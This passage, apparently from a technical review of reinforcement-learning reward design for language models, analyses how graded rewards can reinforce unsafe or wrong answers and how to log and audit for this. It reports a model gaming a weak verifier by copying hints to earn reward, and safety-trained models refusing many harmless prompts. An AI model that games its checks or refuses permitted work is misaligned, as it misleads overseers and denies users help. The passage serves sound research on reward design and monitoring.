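The consistency score can place an unsafe answer above a safe one. According to the grading instructions, a response can earn full consistency if its reasoning deems the request safe and its answer then provides the help. If the reasoning deems the request safe but the answer refuses, the answer contradicts the reasoning and can lose all consistency credit. Suppose two responses to a harmful prompt both fail to notice the danger in their reasoning. One complies, the other gives a bare refusal, and neither earns any usefulness credit:

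| Score | Complies | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reasoning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-maliciousness | 0 | 0.5 |
| Consistency | 1.0 | 0 |
| Usefulness | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Sun and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, but their results suggest that refusals with poor reasoning were common when reinforcement learning began. After a short round of supervised training, their 7-billion-parameter model gave a safe final answer to 78% of one benchmark's prompts, but its reasoning passed the test on only 31%. At least 47% of its responses therefore had a safe answer but failed reasoning. Only some of these would match the example, since the reasoning may have missed one risk while recognizing others.

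In this example, the refusal gets a higher reward if non-maliciousness has more than twice the weight of consistency. Ranking every safe answer above every unsafe one takes a much larger weight, because the worst safe answer gets only half the non-maliciousness weight, while an unsafe answer could in principle get full marks on the other three scores. If those scores keep a weight of 1, non-maliciousness needs a weight above 6.

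The team varied the weights and found that equal weights gave the steadiest training and the best results on two safety benchmarks. Two skewed settings did worse, one with four times the weight on consistency and the other with four times the weight on usefulness. In the example, the extra weight on consistency would widen the gap in favor of complying from 0.5 to 3.5. That setting's poor result fits the calculation, although the paper attributes the problem to imbalance in general.

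Removing the non-maliciousness score reduced safety more than removing the score for safety reasoning or the one for consistency. The share of prompts handled safely fell from 99.6% to 78.2% on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and from 98.4% to 66.4% on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to trick the model. The model still handled most prompts safely because the remaining scores reward recognizing a risk and acting on it.

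The four scores improved the reasoning far more than the final answers. On the benchmark that tests both, a 7B model trained with GRPO and a single safety signal gave safe answers 98.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for SAVeR². But the single-signal model's reasoning passed only 27% of the time, compared with 78% for SAVeR². SAVeR² also used supervised training and selected prompts by difficulty, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

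Rewarding safety on harmful prompts also made the model refuse more harmless ones. Averaged over three test sets, it refused 48% of harmless prompts, up from about 5% before training. Sun and colleagues then added harmless prompts to the training, with a separate reward for recognizing them as harmless and answering them well. This lowered the refusal rate to 22%, but average safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

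The rubric for these benign prompts gives 0.2 points for each of five criteria but, unlike the main reward, sets the whole score to 0 if the answer contains harmful content. However, the full reward for benign prompts is also a sum of separate scores. If the rubric supplies only the usefulness score, as its focus on the final answer suggests, a harmful answer can still earn credit for reasoning and consistency.

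### Paying unsafe answers nothing

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MOCC-R1*, apply a gate to the entire reward. Their model reads a counseling conversation, states how it understands the client, plans a reply and then writes it. The reward is the product of three factors:

1. The safety score is 1 if the reply passes every check and 0 otherwise.
2. The quality score combines similarity to the real counselor's reply (70%), a matching level of empathy (15%), varied wording (10%) and correct format (5%).
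3. The consistency factor runs from 0.5 to 1, depending on how well the plan fits the client and the reply carries out the plan.

The safety check covers omissions as well as harmful statements. One judge decides whether the conversation requires no action, a safety assessment or immediate support. A second judge checks whether the reply meets that requirement. A warm, fluent reply to a suicidal client therefore fails if it leaves out the support the client needs.

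An unsafe reply earns 0, while any correctly formatted safe reply earns at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so an unsafe reply can't outscore a safe one if the judges are right. The gate also keeps unsafe replies from getting positive advantages, because 0 is the lowest possible reward and can't exceed the group mean. A safe reply of low quality can still get a negative advantage.

Zheng and colleagues multiply the quality score by a consistency factor because adding a bonus could reward a coherent but poor reply too much. A fully inconsistent reply keeps half its quality score, and a consistent but unsafe reply still earns nothing. In SAVeR², consistency credit could make an unsafe answer score higher than a safe one.

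Their results are weak evidence of how well the gate works, because the model's replies already passed a separate safety evaluation 99.65% of the time before reinforcement learning. At that rate, only about 1.4% of groups of four would contain an unsafe reply for the gate to penalize. The final model passed 99.76% of the time. Inconsistent responses were more common, so the consistency factor could have a larger effect. They made up 43% of responses from a model trained on safety and quality alone, and 12% when the consistency factor was included.

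### Groups in which every answer is unsafe

The gate gives no signal when all answers in a group are unsafe. A graded reward does, but it may reinforce harmful answers. Suppose a judge rates eight unsafe answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest, and gives six of them a 1 and two a 2. The mean is 1.25, so each answer rated 2 gets an advantage of +0.75, or +1.73 after division by σ. Two correct answers among eight would get the same advantages under a 0/1 reward.

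Reinforcing the two less harmful answers may help if the model would otherwise give worse ones. But as with half credit for one of two constraints, a common, mildly unsafe answer can also hinder the learning of a rare safe one. The difference between a 1 and a 2 may also be the judge's error. When Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.16 without prompt-specific guidelines and 0.10 with them. For a 7B judge, the figures were 0.28 and 0.20. Dividing by σ amplifies such errors when the answers are about equally unsafe.

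In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a binary safety reward and found that half of the groups of eight answers contained only unsafe ones. They point out that graded rewards may give some of these answers positive advantages, but they do not report how often this happens.

If a graded reward had scored the same all-unsafe groups and found any difference within each one, at least one answer per group would have been above the group's mean. As a rough estimate from the reported figure, unsafe answers with positive advantages would then make up at least 6% of all rollouts, or 25% if about half the answers in each group scored above its mean.

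### The cost of giving no signal

Chen and colleagues argue that it is also harmful when the binary reward provides no training signal. In their experiments, models kept giving unsafe answers to difficult prompts, and those answers became more varied in meaning as training went on. They call this unsafe diversification.

Their explanation starts from two terms that some trainers add to GRPO: the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many outputs. When all advantages are zero, only these two terms act on the prompt. Let λ_KL and λ_H be their weights. Chen and colleagues prove that if every answer within reach of the policy is unsafe and earns the same reward, the best policy for these two terms is

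π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, where α = λ_KL/(λ_KL + λ_H)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability for each answer. Because α is below 1, the formula makes common answers less frequent and rare ones more frequent. The team set both weights to 1, so α is 0.5 and the formula takes the square root of each probability, then rescales. If the reference model gives four unsafe answers with probabilities of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, these become about 56%, 19%, 19% and 6%.

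The theorem requires an entropy bonus. Without one, α is 1 and the two terms only pull the model toward the reference model. The theorem also assumes that the model can't reach a safe answer. If the rarest of the four answers were safe, the same flattening would raise its probability from 1% to 6%. The theorem explains why unsafe answers become more diverse but not why they remain frequent, which it assumes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an entropy bonus doesn't inherently favor unsafe answers. The model's behavior on a prompt can also still change after an all-unsafe group, because updates from other prompts change the same parameters.

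A run without the entropy bonus would test this explanation most directly, but they report none. Their settings may also exaggerate the effect, because they gave both terms a weight of 1, while the KL penalty had a weight of 0.005 in MOCC-R1 and 0.001 in the smaller SAVeR² models.

The experiments show that restoring nonzero advantages is not enough. Chen and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B's error by averaging its rates of harmful answers on three benchmarks and its rate of unnecessary refusals on a fourth. GRPO lowered this error from 19.6% to 15.5%. Three existing methods for groups with vanishing advantages did worse than GRPO, with errors of 16.1%, 16.1% and 16.5%.

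### Why a guaranteed order is not enough

A developer can keep graded scores for unsafe answers and still place every safe answer above them by making the credit for safety larger than the most an answer can earn from everything else. For example, if a reward gives 1.5 for being safe and up to 1.3 for usefulness, the least useful safe answer earns 1.5, which is more than any unsafe answer can earn.

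This ordering doesn't prevent sign inversions. Suppose one safe but barely useful answer gets a reward of 1.6, a very useful unsafe one gets 1.2, and six other unsafe ones get 0.1 each. The mean is 3.4/8 = 0.425. The safe answer has an advantage of +1.175 and the six low-scoring answers have −0.325 each, but the very useful unsafe answer also has a positive advantage, +0.775.

CoRPO's clipped baseline would correct the signs of these advantages. With a threshold of 1.4, the three kinds of answer get advantages of +0.2, −0.2 and −1.3. But because clipping barely changes the average update, training would still favor useful unsafe answers over useless ones.

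Chen and colleagues handle the conflict by scoring harmful and benign prompts differently. On harmful prompts, a correctly formatted answer earns only its safety score, so usefulness can't compensate for harm. On benign prompts, it earns the lower of its safety score and the average of its safety, utility and honesty scores. Since scores range from 0 to 1, a fully safe answer to a benign prompt always earns at least 1/3, and an answer with a safety score below 1/3 can't outrank it, however useful it is.

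The second rule can also correct the product's ranking by placing the refusal above the half-safe answer. If both answers are fully honest, the half-safe, fully helpful answer earns 0.5 and the briefly explained refusal earns (1 + 0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.73. A safe and fully helpful answer earns 1, so the model still earns less by refusing a benign prompt than by answering it well.

On harmful prompts, however, a reward model gives continuous safety scores, so groups of entirely unsafe answers can again produce positive advantages. The method could even concentrate training on the answers that receive them. It pairs the answer with the highest advantage with the one with the lowest, then the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, and keeps the 75% of pairs with the largest gaps. In a group of eight unsafe answers, two scored 2 and six scored 1, this always keeps both 2s, which are the answers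 GRPO reinforces.

### Supplying a safe answer

A model can't learn what a safe answer looks like from comparisons among unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues therefore add supervised training on a safe reference answer for every harmful prompt. This directly raises the probability of that answer, even when all sampled answers are equally unsafe, though unsafe answers can still receive positive advantages. MedGuardBench's guard training used a related remedy, replacing the worst rollout in some groups with a reference answer.

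The complete method, Beacon, reduced the average error on Qwen3-8B to 1.9%. Harmful answers fell from 27.7% under GRPO to 4.0% on one benchmark and from 30.1% to 2.0% on another. Without reference answers, Beacon's average error was 4.7%. Much of the advantage over GRPO may come from the supervised data, because ThinkSafe, the supervised method that supplied the reference answers, had an average error of 4.5% by itself.

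When reference answers were added to the filter for high-contrast pairs, the share of safe answers to harmful prompts rose from 24% to 50%, and Chen and colleagues credit the reference answers for the gain. But the share was also 50% in a run of the same experiment that had no reference answers and combined the filter with the separate rewards and a KL penalty on benign prompts, which weakens that explanation. Adding reference answers to that version barely changed the share but lowered the final error, so they may help in some other way.

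In *SaFeR-VLM*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2025) have models that read images and text produce their own safe answers during training, with five rollouts per prompt. If a judge marks a rollout as unsafe, the model explains what was wrong with it and tries again. The trainer scores the new answer and applies the resulting advantage only to the explanation and the new answer, so the unsafe attempt is neither rewarded nor penalized.

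This can turn an all-unsafe group into a useful one if the model can correct itself. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, rewards for reasoning and answers raised average safety from 35.8% to 63.8%. Adding reflection and correction raised it to 70.2%, and helpfulness rose from 75.2% to 79.0%. On one benchmark, however, safety rose by nine percentage points while helpfulness fell by five.

The formula doesn't repeat the safety check on the corrected answer. Safety awareness is one of five criteria in that answer's score, alongside logic, use of evidence, image grounding and factual accuracy. If the five had equal weights, an unsafe correction with 1 out of 10 for safety and 9 for everything else would earn 7.4, more than the 5.8 for a safe answer with 9 for safety and 5 for everything else.

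Corrected answers can also lower the advantage of answers that were safe from the start. If four corrected answers receive 1.6 each and one directly safe answer receives 1.1, the group mean is 1.5 and the directly safe answer gets an advantage of −0.4. The model wrote the corrections after seeing its own mistake, so the mean combines rewards for answers produced under different conditions.

*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning. The model writes reference documents, reasoning and answers for both harmful and ordinary prompts, then trains on the best of them. A judge rates each candidate from 1 to 5, and a candidate qualifies only if it passes the required checks and scores at least 4. This threshold doesn't depend on the candidates' average, so an answer rated 2 is rejected even if the others are rated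 1. If no candidate qualifies, the model tries again with the judge's feedback for up to three rounds before the pipeline drops the prompt from the reasoning data.

For Qwen3-4B, this stage reduced the average success rate of harmful requests from 34.1% to 6.6%. The model therefore began reinforcement learning with many more safe answers to learn from. After GRPO on a mix of safety and general prompts, it scored 5.9 points higher on safety and 4.0 points higher on general ability than the model without this stage. Replacing the mix with only general prompts and no safety reward lowered final safety by 13.2 points for the model without this stage, but by only 1.4 points for the model with it.

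## How to detect sign inversions during training

Few of the training runs described so far include a count of how often GRPO reinforced a wrong answer. Counting takes little computation because the trainer already has the rewards and advantages. But the trainer often lacks a correct/incorrect label that is separate from the reward.

### What to log for each rollout

A team needs four values for every rollout:

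- an identifier for its group, so that rollouts for the same prompt and step can be compared later
- the graded reward, with its components if the reward is a sum
- a correct/incorrect label from a check that doesn't use the graded reward, such as a full test suite or a known answer
- the final advantage, meaning the number that multiplies the gradient after division by σ, length bonuses, batch averaging and any other step

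It also helps to store the rollout's length and its advantage right after the trainer subtracts the baseline. If the sign is correct at that point and wrong at the end, a later step changed it.

Labels made by applying a cutoff to the graded reward can't reveal an order inversion. If a wrong answer scores 0.7 and a correct one 0.5, a cutoff of 0.6 labels both incorrectly, so the reward looks consistent with the labels. The developer looput (2025) had a similar problem with verl, the library that Garg and colleagues used, and proposed saving the known answer with each stored rollout because the output and score alone made it hard to tell a real failure from a fault in the reward model.

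### What training libraries record by default

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for GRPO in the open-source library TRL, lists about 20 metrics, including the mean reward, its standard deviation, output lengths and clipping rates. None combines the sign of an advantage with correctness. The trainer logs the outputs themselves only if the user turns this on. A custom reward function can add a label to the table of logged outputs and plot its own metrics, such as accuracy. But the function runs before the trainer computes advantages, so recording the final advantage alongside the label may require changing the trainer.

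*Training Metrics* for RLinf, another training library, lists the largest, smallest and mean advantage in each batch. You can't detect an inversion from these values because, with the group mean as baseline, the mean advantage is zero and any group with unequal rewards has a positive maximum and a negative minimum, whichever outputs are correct.

Several libraries log the fraction of groups with identical rewards. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, which covers the training of diffusion models, treats a value that stays above, for example, 0.5 as a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen task difficulty. Partial credit lowers this fraction by making rewards unequal within all-fail groups. Every all-fail group with unequal rewards reinforces at least one failure, so the metric can improve because sign inversions have increased.

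### Measures and what each one catches

| Measure | Definition | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced failures | Incorrect rollouts with a positive advantage, as a share of all rollouts | Sign inversions that favor wrong answers |
| Penalized successes | Correct rollouts with a negative advantage, as a share of all rollouts | Sign inversions that work against correct answers |
| Order inversions | Pairs of one correct and one incorrect output from the same group in which the incorrect one has the higher reward, as a share of all such pairs | Faults in the reward itself |
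| Failures' share of positive advantage | Sum of the advantages of reinforced failures, divided by the sum of all positive advantages | Whether the reinforced failures have large or negligible advantages |
| Successes' share of negative advantage | The same calculation for penalized successes | Whether the penalties on correct answers are large |
| Loss ratio | Loss from positive advantages divided by loss from negative ones, both as absolute values | Whether the model learns mainly from reinforcement or from penalties |

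A correct output can receive a negative advantage even when nothing is wrong, because the lower-scoring answers in a mostly correct group fall below the group's mean reward. But if a group contains only one correct output, that output can fall below the mean only when a wrong output scores higher.

Ties between a correct and an incorrect output need a separate count. They are harmless if the reward gives both outputs the same mediocre score, but a tie also occurs when the checker accepts a wrong answer and both outputs score 1.

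Some trainers normalize each reward component separately before adding them up, and Hugging Face offers this as an option. The advantages can then rank outputs differently from the total reward, so the team should repeat the count of order inversions using the final advantages instead of the rewards.

The loss ratio says little about GRPO. Subtracting the group mean makes the advantages in each group sum to zero, so the ratio is 1 if every rollout has equal weight, with or without inversions. Garg and colleagues report a ratio of about 1 throughout GRPO training. With CoRPO it started near 0.3 and rose, as the share of samples whose baseline was the group mean grew from 30% to 80%. (A figure caption in their paper describes the ratio as negative over positive, but 0.3 fits the formula in the text, since penalties dominated CoRPO's early updates.)

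### Pseudocode and a worked group

The following code computes every measure separately for each pass rate. R is the reward and A is the final advantage.

```
for each group g:
    b = (number of correct rollouts in g) / (size of g)
    for each rollout i in g:
        n[b] += 1
        if A[i] > 0: pos[b] += A[i]
        if A[i] < 0: neg[b] += -A[i]
        if i is incorrect and A[i] > 0:
            fail[b] += 1;  fail_weight[b] += A[i]
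        if i is correct and A[i] < 0:
            succ[b] += 1;  succ_weight[b] += -A[i]
    for each correct i and incorrect j in g:
        pairs[b] += 1
        if R[j] > R[i]:  order[b] += 1
        if R[j] == R[i]: ties[b] += 1

for each b, and for the whole batch:
    report fail/n, succ/n, order/pairs, ties/pairs,
           fail_weight/pos, succ_weight/neg, pos/neg
    (skip any ratio whose denominator is zero)
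```

Suppose two of the eight outputs in a group are correct, but a judge has badly underrated one of them. The mean reward is 0.4. The last column shows the advantages under CoRPO's clipped baseline with a correctness threshold of 0.8.

| Output | Correct | Reward | Advantage, group mean | Advantage, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| B | Yes | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
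| C | No | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| D | No | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| E, F, G | No | 0.2 each | −0.2 each | −0.6 each |
| H | No | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The two correct and six incorrect outputs form 12 pairs. The code then gives:

| Measure | Group mean | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced failures | 2/8 = 25% | 0 |
| Penalized successes | 1/8 = 12.5% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| Order inversions | 2/12 = 17% | 2/12 = 17% |
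| Ties | 0 | 0 |
| Failures' share of positive advantage | 0.5/1.1 = 45% | 0 |
| Successes' share of negative advantage | 0.1/1.1 = 9% | 0.5/3.4 = 15% |
| Loss ratio | 1.1/1.1 = 1 | 0.2/3.4 = 0.06 |

Clipping the baseline removes the reinforced failures but leaves the order inversions, because C and D still outscore B. A team that monitored only reinforced failures would wrongly conclude that clipping had solved the problem.

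The model may still be learning C and D even when no failures are reinforced, because changing the baseline barely affects the average update. The direct test is whether outputs like C and D become more frequent. A simple version is to plot the mean graded reward next to the pass rate. If the reward rises while the pass rate stays flat, the model is earning more partial credit on failures or improving answers that were already correct, and the mean reward among failures shows which.

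The code gives every rollout equal weight, but some loss functions don't. By default, Hugging Face divides the summed loss by the number of tokens in the batch, so a rollout with twice as many tokens counts twice as much. If C and D were twice as long as the other rollouts, failures would supply 62.5% of the positive signal instead of 45%, and the loss ratio would be 1.45. With such a loss, the weighted measures should multiply each advantage by the rollout's length.

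### Breaking the counts down by pass rate

Garg and colleagues expect reinforced failures mainly on hard tasks, but their 18% figure comes from one batch early in GRPO training and isn't broken down by difficulty. Breaking it down by pass rate would test their claim and show which remedy to use.

When every sample in a group fails, every positive advantage goes to a failure, and there is no passing sample to compare the failures with. A reward that scores some failures above correct answers can therefore go unnoticed on the hardest prompts. One way to detect this is to score a known correct answer to the same prompt and check whether any failure scores higher.

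If failed outputs receive positive advantages in groups with one or two correct outputs, and there are few order inversions (cases where a failed output gets a higher reward than a correct one), this suggests that the baseline is too low. Many order inversions, at any pass rate, suggest a problem with the reward. Correct outputs with negative advantages should be concentrated in groups where most outputs are correct.

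At a pass rate of 75%, reinforced failures can't exceed 25% of rollouts, so dividing by the number of failures instead of by the number of rollouts gives a fairer comparison between easy and hard prompts. The pass rate of a single group is noisy. If the model solves a prompt 20% of the time, 17% of its groups of eight contain no correct answer. Averaging the pass rate over several visits to the same prompt identifies hard prompts more reliably.

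### How precise a single batch is

The earlier version of the Cerebras study measured its 18% on 512 rollouts. If these were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 512) = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points, for a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 21%. But the 512 rollouts came from 64 groups of eight. Rollouts in a group share a prompt and a baseline, so reinforced failures tend to occur together.

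The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (G − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between rollouts in the same group. If ρ is 0.3, the factor for groups of eight is 3.1 and the standard error rises to 3.0 points. In the most clustered case, each affected group would have seven reinforced failures and the other groups none, and the standard error would be 4.4 points. A team can estimate the standard error without knowing ρ by computing the share of reinforced failures in each group and dividing the standard deviation of these shares by the square root of the number of groups.

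With a standard error of 3.0 points per batch, the difference between two settings measured on one batch each has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a drop from 18% to 12% could easily be chance. Averaging ten batches of different prompts for each setting reduces the standard error of the difference to 1.3 points.

### Replaying stored rollouts with a binary reward

A team can test the advantage code on stored rollouts, without training a model, by replacing each graded reward with its 0/1 label and rerunning the code with the outputs, lengths and groups unchanged. When the baseline is the group mean, 0/1 rewards alone cannot cause a sign inversion, so any failure that is still reinforced or success that is still penalized must come from a later step, such as a length bonus or an average over the batch. Inversions that disappear depended on the graded scores.

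Weng and colleagues had no correctness labels when they replayed rollouts to test a length rule, so they derived their 0/1 rewards from the graded scores. This tests how sensitive the rule is to graded scores, but it can't detect wrong answers that received high scores.

A replay also can't show what the model would have learned, because a model trained on a different reward would have produced different outputs. Testing whether inversions do harm requires new training runs. The cleanest design changes only the affected advantages, as Weng and colleagues did by setting reversed advantages to zero. It also repeats each setting with several seeds.

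### Resampling groups from a larger pool

Garg and colleagues measured how far the mean of eight rewards strays from the policy's expected reward. They sampled 128 rollouts for each of 80 training tasks and treated the mean reward of the 128 as the true expected reward. They then drew 30 groups of eight from the same rollouts and compared each group's baseline, its mean reward, with the 128-rollout mean.

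GRPO's baseline was too low in nearly half of the groups at every level of difficulty. CoRPO's was never too low on medium and hard tasks. On hard tasks it couldn't be, because the true means were all below the threshold and CoRPO's baseline can't go below it. On easy tasks, CoRPO reduced the error in the advantages by 30%.

This check measures errors in the baseline, not sign inversions. With labels added, the same pool can separate two kinds of reinforced failure. Take two prompts on which correct answers earn 1, partly correct ones earn 0.4 and the rest earn 0:

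| | Hard prompt | Medium prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs earning 1 | 10% | 40% |
| Share earning 0.4 | 30% | 30% |
| Share earning 0 | 60% | 30% |
| Expected reward | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Chance that a 0.4 output gets a positive advantage in a group of eight | 90% | 19% |

On the hard prompt, a reward of 0.4 exceeds the expected reward, so larger groups would reinforce the failure more reliably. Only a different reward or baseline would change the sign of the advantage. On the medium prompt, 0.4 is below the expected reward, so the failure gets a positive advantage only when the other seven outputs happen to be poor, which would be rarer in larger groups.

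The Cerebras check used 10,240 rollouts, the same number as 20 training batches of 512. A check of this size is practical once before a long run or after a change to the reward. If a hard prompt's pool of 128 rollouts contains no correct answer, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2%.

### When no trusted label exists

All of these measures require the label to be right. If the only label comes from the verifier that supplies the reward, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts counts as a success. It receives a reward of 1 and a positive advantage in every mixed group, so the monitor detects no inversion.

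In September 2026, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyzed this case for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They assume a 0/1 verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let a be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and e the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The mean reward is a, and the true success rate is a(1 − e). They prove that, when training follows the exact gradient of the reward in tiny steps, the success rate falls while the reward rises exactly when

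a × (rate of change of e) > (1 − e) × (rate of change of a)

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted outputs are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more outputs. Suppose the verifier accepts 70% of outputs and 30% of those are wrong, so 49% of all outputs are correct. If the verifier then accepts 71% of outputs and 32% of those are wrong, the success rate falls to 48.3% even though the reward rises.

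The reward doesn't distinguish accepted errors from correct answers, so other factors decide which grows faster. Let s_E, s_C and s_R be the gradients of the log-probabilities of accepted errors, correct answers and rejected answers. The share of errors grows when

(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + e‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0

The second term is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are. The first term is positive if parameter changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor errors over correct answers. If the first term is negative enough, it can stop the errors from spreading. In a softmax model with one output of each kind, the condition simplifies, and the share of errors grows if the accepted error is more common than the correct answer.

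Moya and colleagues simulated a policy whose outputs share features, with an initial acceptance rate of two thirds. When 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. In the 30% case, changing only the features of the rejected outputs could make the decline start earlier or prevent it.

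### Why more logging cannot solve this

Moya and colleagues prove that logging more, even every probability and gradient, does not guarantee in general that a team can find wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They compare two worlds with the same verifier, starting model and random choices. In the first, every accepted answer is correct, and in the second, some are wrong. Because training never uses true correctness, the model samples the same outputs, gets the same rewards and makes the same updates in both. The logs are identical, so any monitor that relies only on them must either raise a false alarm in the first world or miss the errors in the second.

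Even if we know that errors exist, no monitor can guarantee the right label for an accepted answer, because the same logs can fit whether that answer is correct or incorrect. A correction based on the logs alone also can't guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. If the correct and incorrect answers were swapped, the logs would stay the same but the correction would have the opposite effect.

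The same reasoning applies to graded rewards, as long as the reward is the only part of training that depends directly on whether an answer is correct. The logs can show how scores changed but not whether the high-scoring answers were right.

The theorems rule out a guarantee for every possible task, but success is still possible on a particular one. Knowledge of the task can exclude some possibilities about which responses are correct. For example, a reviewer can tell that a program that merely prints the expected test outputs is wrong because they understand the task, and the verifier's rewards don't provide that understanding.

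### Auditing a sample

An audit checks some of the answers independently, for example with an expert or a more thorough test suite. To estimate the number of reinforced failures, a team can audit each positive-advantage rollout with a known probability, then divide the number of errors found by that probability. Suppose 92 of 512 rollouts are reinforced failures and the audit probability is 1/4. The team would find about 23 errors and multiply by four. Auditing only a sample adds a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points to the estimated rate for that batch.

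Moya and colleagues use the same weighting to correct the training itself. Their method, projected audit correction, has three steps:

1. It uses the audited errors to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes accepted errors more likely.
2. It removes the part of that direction that would change the verifier's acceptance rate.
3. It subtracts the remainder from the ordinary update.

The correction leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged to first order, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. The proof requires the correction to outweigh the verifier's push toward errors, and the audits to cover all the errors the policy produces. Partial audits can also work if the direction they reveal is similar to the direction for all errors.

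They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with a task in which it replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on a mix of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. Each run then used 320 sampled outputs over 20 rounds, and the results are averages over five seeds:

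| Model | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With correction, all accepted outputs audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

GRPO looked nearly perfect when measured by the verifier's reward alone. Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs instead of all of them reduced the average number of labels per run from 293 to 72 and lowered correctness by two points.

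Step 2, the projection, mattered less than the audits. The final success rate was slightly higher without it, at 98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter. But it helped early on. After five rounds, 85.0% of outputs were correct with the projection and 65.6% without it.

The test favored audits. The only common error was a copied hint, so a few labels were enough to identify the direction to avoid. The trainer also scaled each correction to be at least as large as the optimizer's step, which gave those few labels a strong influence. Errors in a real coding task take many forms, and some may be too rare for a small audit to find. The model also started out producing more accepted errors than correct answers (39.1% against 30.5%), and the softmax model predicts that errors will spread under that condition.

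The audit labels were also always right. An auditor who makes the same mistakes as the verifier would leave those errors in place. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so they audit only accepted outputs. Where that assumption is doubtful, a team should also audit some rejected outputs, because auditing only accepted ones won't reveal correct answers that training is suppressing.
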